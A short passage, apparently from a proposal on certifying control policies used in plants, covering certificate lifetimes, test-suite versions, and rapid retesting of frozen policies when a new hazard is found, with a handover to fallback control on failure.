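A plant certificate could similarly last three years, with the suite version printed on it. When a new version only adds harder scenarios of a known kind, existing certificates could run to their end date. Applying the new version immediately would penalize plants that had met every requirement.

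Tests for a newly discovered hazard can't wait that long. The certifier should keep a frozen copy of each certified policy so that it can run the new scenarios within days, at the pool's expense. If policy 3.2 fails 12 of 300 double dips, its failure rate is about 4%, four times the limit. The certifier would immediately tell every plant that uses the policy to hand control to the fallback whenever a second dip follows within ten minutes. The supplier could then retrain the policy and submit the new version for testing.
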